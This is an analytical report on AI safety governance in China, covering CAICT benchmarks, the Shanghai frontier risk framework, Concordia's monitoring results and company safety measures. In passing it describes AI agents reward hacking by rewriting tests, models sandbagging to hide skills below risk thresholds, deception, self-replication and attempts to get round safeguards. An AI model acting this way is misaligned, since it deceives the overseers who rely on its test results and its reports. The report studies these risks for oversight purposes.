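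CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and found sensitive material in 6% of its reasoning processes. CAICT called this a new kind of content security risk. It also reported a 200% rise in harmful output under attack for a model it identified only as "a domestic reasoning large model" released in 2025, though a customer choosing between Chinese models would need the name.

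In the same November 2025 report, CAICT ranked governance priorities by the severity and likelihood of harm and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over AGI a medium to low priority because it considered this very severe but unlikely in the near term, though it recommended long-term monitoring. Concordia was surprised to find nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, given Yu's warning in July.

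On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which added sections on frontier safety, agents, and particular settings such as energy and finance. The frontier safety section covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia called this the benchmark's most comprehensive overhaul yet, and noted that the results CAICT published in 2025 had covered only hallucinations and coding security, fewer topics than the original benchmark did.

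The first test results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia reported that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks.

The 2026 round was also voluntary. According to ChinAI, companies could register their models for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise results. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register. The 2025 coding tests have an advantage here because open-source models can be tested without their makers' permission.

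### Do the pledges show convergence with the West?

Singer described the December 2024 pledges as part of a "surprising consensus" between leading American and Chinese developers on the need for safeguards. He thought China often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Party's own language, before joining the international effort. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration at Bletchley in 2023. He hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments and publish safety frameworks. MiniMax and 01.AI soon signed the commitments but did not publish frameworks.

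Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, objected in 2025 that Singer had mistaken shared vocabulary for shared meaning. His main evidence is a national standard for generative AI, released that March, to which 10 of the 17 signatories had contributed. It requires developers to red-team their models with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. The first of the 31 risks they must cover are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Colville concludes that "safety" in the pledge probably means chiefly what it means in the standard.

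He also asked three Chinese models, in English, for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. This is good evidence that the companies obey political content rules, but it doesn't rule out that they also carefully tested whether their models help with bioweapons.

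The text of the commitments doesn't fully support either reading. Singer writes that both sets of companies promise red-teaming "to identify severe threats", but the second AIIA commitment doesn't mention severe threats, and its examples are ordinary commercial uses. The Chinese companies mostly copied procedures: a responsible team, tests before release and public disclosure. Colville cannot point to political control in the pledge itself, which doesn't mention socialist values, national unity or social stability. The text does support a weaker version of his objection, because it leaves "safety" undefined and a company could therefore present the political red-teaming it already does for regulators as fulfilment of the pledge.

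CAICT leads the commitments, and its actions are better evidence than the wording. It recommended OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks to the signatories and tested whether coding models would help with cyberattacks, which are a central worry for Western developers too. Both actions support Singer's view. But CAICT also wrote in November 2025 that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. This is close to Colville's point.

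Convergence is therefore greatest on cyber misuse and much weaker on loss of control. After the 2026 Shanghai conference, the Asia Society similarly thought that proposals to stop criminals from misusing AI in cyber, biological and chemical fields had better prospects than proposals about loss of control. There are signs of movement on loss of control too. In September 2026, Concordia's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

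## Company practice against a full risk framework and model tests

Chinese researchers are publishing more about severe AI risks, but companies still disclose little about how they handle those risks in their own models. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Research groups were still concentrated at universities, so the papers provide little evidence of what companies do before releasing a model.

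The generic practices companies disclosed under the AIIA commitments in 2025 don't fill this gap. Concordia's 2025 yearly report covered May 2024 to June 2025. The next edition came out on 14 July 2026, with an interactive website.

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 Chinese model releases and found that 813 had no safety disclosure, China Economic Review reported. The releases came from nine prominent developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. These developers may have run tests privately.

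Chinese companies are also missing from the list of twelve developers with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. The list does include Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Cohere from Canada.

Having a framework is a low standard, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found many elements missing or vague. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median, which puts the median at about 18%. A Chinese company's framework could therefore match a typical foreign one without being very ambitious.

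### The framework from Shanghai

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. Concordia AI called it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from such models. It covers seven risks: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

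For each risk, the framework uses a yellow line as an early-warning indicator and a red line to mark a level of danger that nobody should tolerate. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the yellow and red lines, it has to strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model and how. Past the red line, it has to suspend development, deployment or both.

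The framework has six parts. A developer worried about cyberattacks would go through them roughly as follows (the two lines in step 2 are invented examples):

1. Risk identification: it recognises that people could use its model to break into computer systems.
2. Risk thresholds: before testing, it sets a yellow line, such as the ability to break into a weakly defended practice network, and a red line, such as the ability to take over a well-defended one without human help.
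3. Risk analysis: it tests the model and considers where people will use it, who might misuse it and what new abilities it would give them.
4. Risk evaluation: it compares the results with the two lines.
5. Risk mitigation: if the model has crossed the yellow line, the developer adds safeguards and limits access. If the model has crossed the red line, work or release stops.
6. Risk governance: it decides who is responsible for these decisions and who checks them.

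The order matters because a company that sets its thresholds after seeing the test results can always put them just above its newest model's results. Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 included elements of steps 3 and 5, but the company had not published a version of step 2.

No company appears to have publicly adopted the framework. Shanghai AI Lab has applied it in its own research but cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek do the same.

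### What the first evaluation found

A long technical report accompanied the framework. According to Concordia AI, the report covers tests of 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed the lines. Some accounts give a figure above 20, but Concordia's is probably more reliable because its technical staff contributed to the report.

None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks, and said that a firmer conclusion would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen.

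The biological weapons tests weren't good enough to show whether most models had crossed even the early-warning line, so the finding of "no red line crossed" is less reassuring than it sounds. The cyber result is out of date. It covers models from mid-2025, a year before Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability.

Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also proposes ways to reduce the risks it measures. Its listed authors are all from the lab. The project's website, AI45Lab, lists "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, among the behaviours to test for. Sandbagging is a problem for the whole approach because a model that hides a skill can appear to be below a yellow line it has crossed.

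### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia AI also runs its own tests on a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered four kinds of risk and 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia summarised the results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

A model gets a Capability Score for its dangerous skills and a Safety Score for its safeguards and behaviour. The Risk Index combines the two, so it rises as a model gets better at a subject such as biology and falls as the model gets better at refusing harmful requests.

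| Risk | Rise in the highest index in a year | Capability | Safeguards or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 31% | Top score for exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 | No separate refusal figure in the summary |
| Biological | 38% | Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting lab protocols | On one test, 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests and 35% refused fewer than 20% |
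| Chemical | 17% | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose slightly | 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests and 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| Loss of control | 50% | No separate figure in the summary | Only four models scored above 80 for honesty, and 30% scored below 50 |

The percentages in the second column are for a cumulative maximum, the highest index that any model has reached so far. One reckless release raises it permanently, even if every other developer improves. This makes it a poor way to judge an industry, though it is a reasonable way to track the worst model available to an attacker.

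The results for individual model families are more useful for comparing companies. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had low risk indices throughout. The indices for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen rose early and then fell on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply on biological risk, while the sharp rise on loss of control was in Grok, from the American company xAI. Only the GPT and Claude families stayed above 80 out of 100 throughout on a test with 31 methods of getting round a model's safeguards.

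The best two families were American, but the rest don't divide clearly by country. The decline for three Chinese families is the best evidence in Concordia's work that some Chinese models were becoming safer in practice, but it doesn't show why. The companies may have been responding to severe risks, or their models may have become better at refusing in general because regulators require refusals for political content.

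Open-weight models did about as well on safety as closed ones across most of the field. But refusal tests measure a model as released, and people can later train the refusals out of an open model. The Capability Score is therefore the better guide to what a determined attacker could get out of such a model.

Loss of control is the hardest of the four to measure. The first report relied partly on an honesty test because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Concordia called honesty a proxy and an early-warning sign. A model could still score poorly without being close to escaping human control, or score well but behave differently as an agent.

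In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had been improving in the first quarter of the year, while safety on loss of control had been stagnating. This difference makes sense because training a model to refuse questions about pathogens is simpler than stopping it from deceiving its users. A company's customers and regulators will also notice if the model answers those questions.

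Concordia's update of 12 August was more alarming. It reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. In the first report, the largest rise over a year was 50%. Models became much more capable between the two reports, especially at hacking, but Concordia also launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. If the new version used harder tests or a different scale, some of the increase could come from the change in method. The old and new figures should not go on one graph unless Concordia has recalculated the old ones.

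### ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot in October 2026

Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued on 1 December that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In October, Concordia's newsletter had covered three company measures that fit this view. At least one of these measures has no evidence that it works, and none has more than a single internal test.

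ByteDance has a new department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness in Seed, its AI research unit. The Chinese outlet The Paper reported the news from an internal email it had obtained, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The Paper described the department as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*.

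The department's remit is unusually specific for a Chinese company. Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026) reports that it includes agent safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed also began a worldwide search for 10 researchers. But the remit and the hiring don't show how effective the department is. That will be easier to judge once ByteDance releases a model with test results for those risks, or delays one because of them.

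ByteDance had reportedly set up another department, for AI data and safety, two months earlier. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) places it at the top level of the company, alongside Seed and the video app Douyin. Only the department inside Seed has a reported remit covering weapons.

On 15 October, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. This work is relevant to loss of control because it deals with models that pursue a score instead of what people wanted. But DeepSeek would have a commercial reason to do it anyway, since customers don't want an agent that cheats.

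Outsiders can measure whether such methods work. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs. A clear fall in the cheating rate from one DeepSeek model to the next on a test like this would be better evidence that DeepSeek's methods work than its own description of its training.

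Moonshot, which has signed neither the Seoul nor the AIIA commitments, gave the most evidence. On 24 October it said that it had reduced the hacking abilities of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and would publish the weights by 4 November, according to the Reuters report *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). The company had removed cybersecurity data from the model's training material, including its reinforcement learning environments. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which is based on the Reuters story.

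This approach suits open weights better than refusal training does, because an attacker would have to use new data to teach the model a skill it never learned. But the drop was under ten percentage points, and K3.1 Pro still did better than Moonshot's previous model, so the measures slowed the growth of a dangerous skill without reversing it. The test was also Moonshot's own, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the drop or shown how much further training would undo it.

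Moonshot also said that it aims not to publish weights that would push the absolute limit of cyber capabilities further. This is the closest thing to a risk threshold in the three cases. Its weakness is that the limit moves whenever another developer releases a stronger model, whereas a red line in the Shanghai framework is supposed to stay fixed. If every company follows Moonshot's rule, none will extend the limit, but if one company ignores it, the others can match that company's model without breaking the rule.

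The decision was also made under some government pressure. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of automated tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot may have acted out of concern about misuse, in anticipation of the rules, or both.

### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, grades developers in a regular index. In the latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, DeepSeek failed, as did xAI and the French company Mistral. The institute treated inadequate safety as a global rather than a regional problem.

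Seven outside reviewers gave the grades using 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied largely on public material and a survey that four of the nine companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not answer. Existential safety, which includes preparation for loss of control, was the weakest category across the industry. This matches Concordia's May 2026 finding, although the institute graded companies and Concordia tested models.

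Concordia and the institute differ more on DeepSeek. Concordia's first monitoring report showed DeepSeek's misuse indices falling, but the institute still gave the company a failing grade the following summer. These findings can both be right, because a company can train its models to refuse dangerous requests more often and still publish no policy on when it would stop. SemiAnalysis's count also measures disclosure, and it supports the institute's assessment.

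The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, takes a harsher view. Its *Red Lines* (2026) calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security, and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models and open weights. Unlike Concordia, the think tank sees China as a rival, but neither treats Chinese models as too weak to matter.

### Concordia as author and assessor

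Concordia AI helped write the framework, contributed to the tests based on it, and runs a platform that ranks the same companies' models. An organisation in this position could favour tests that make its own framework look necessary, or be lenient with companies whose cooperation it needs.

The first worry is less serious. The framework resembles those of foreign developers, and Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that Shanghai AI Lab's work built on global best practices. The companies also fall short of standards Concordia did not write, such as the Seoul commitments. Many of the platform's tests, such as CyBench for hacking and MASK for honesty, come from other research groups, so outsiders can rerun them. Concordia still chooses which tests to include and how to combine them, which can change a ranking.

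Concordia's financial conflicts of interest have been a more serious concern since November 2026, when it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 that DeepSeek had commissioned. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome.

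These are good terms, and they are much more open than Concordia's 2024 disclosure, which did not name its clients. They deal with pressure on this one report but don't remove Concordia's hope of being hired again, either by DeepSeek or by a competitor that has read how Concordia treated DeepSeek. Financial auditors have the same problem, and the usual protection is a second firm that can check the work.

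Commissioning the evaluation is also a step forward for DeepSeek, which had disclosed little about safety before. Most Chinese releases have not had an outside evaluation with a named assessor. If the number in the model's name is its date, 13 August, the evaluation came out more than three months later, too late for outsiders to use it in judging whether DeepSeek should release the model.

The field is so small that there are few fully independent checks. Ng helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large review of the evidence by experts from many countries. So did Singer, one of the main outside commentators on the Chinese pledges. This doesn't make either of them wrong, but agreement between Concordia and that report is weaker evidence than agreement between Concordia and SemiAnalysis.
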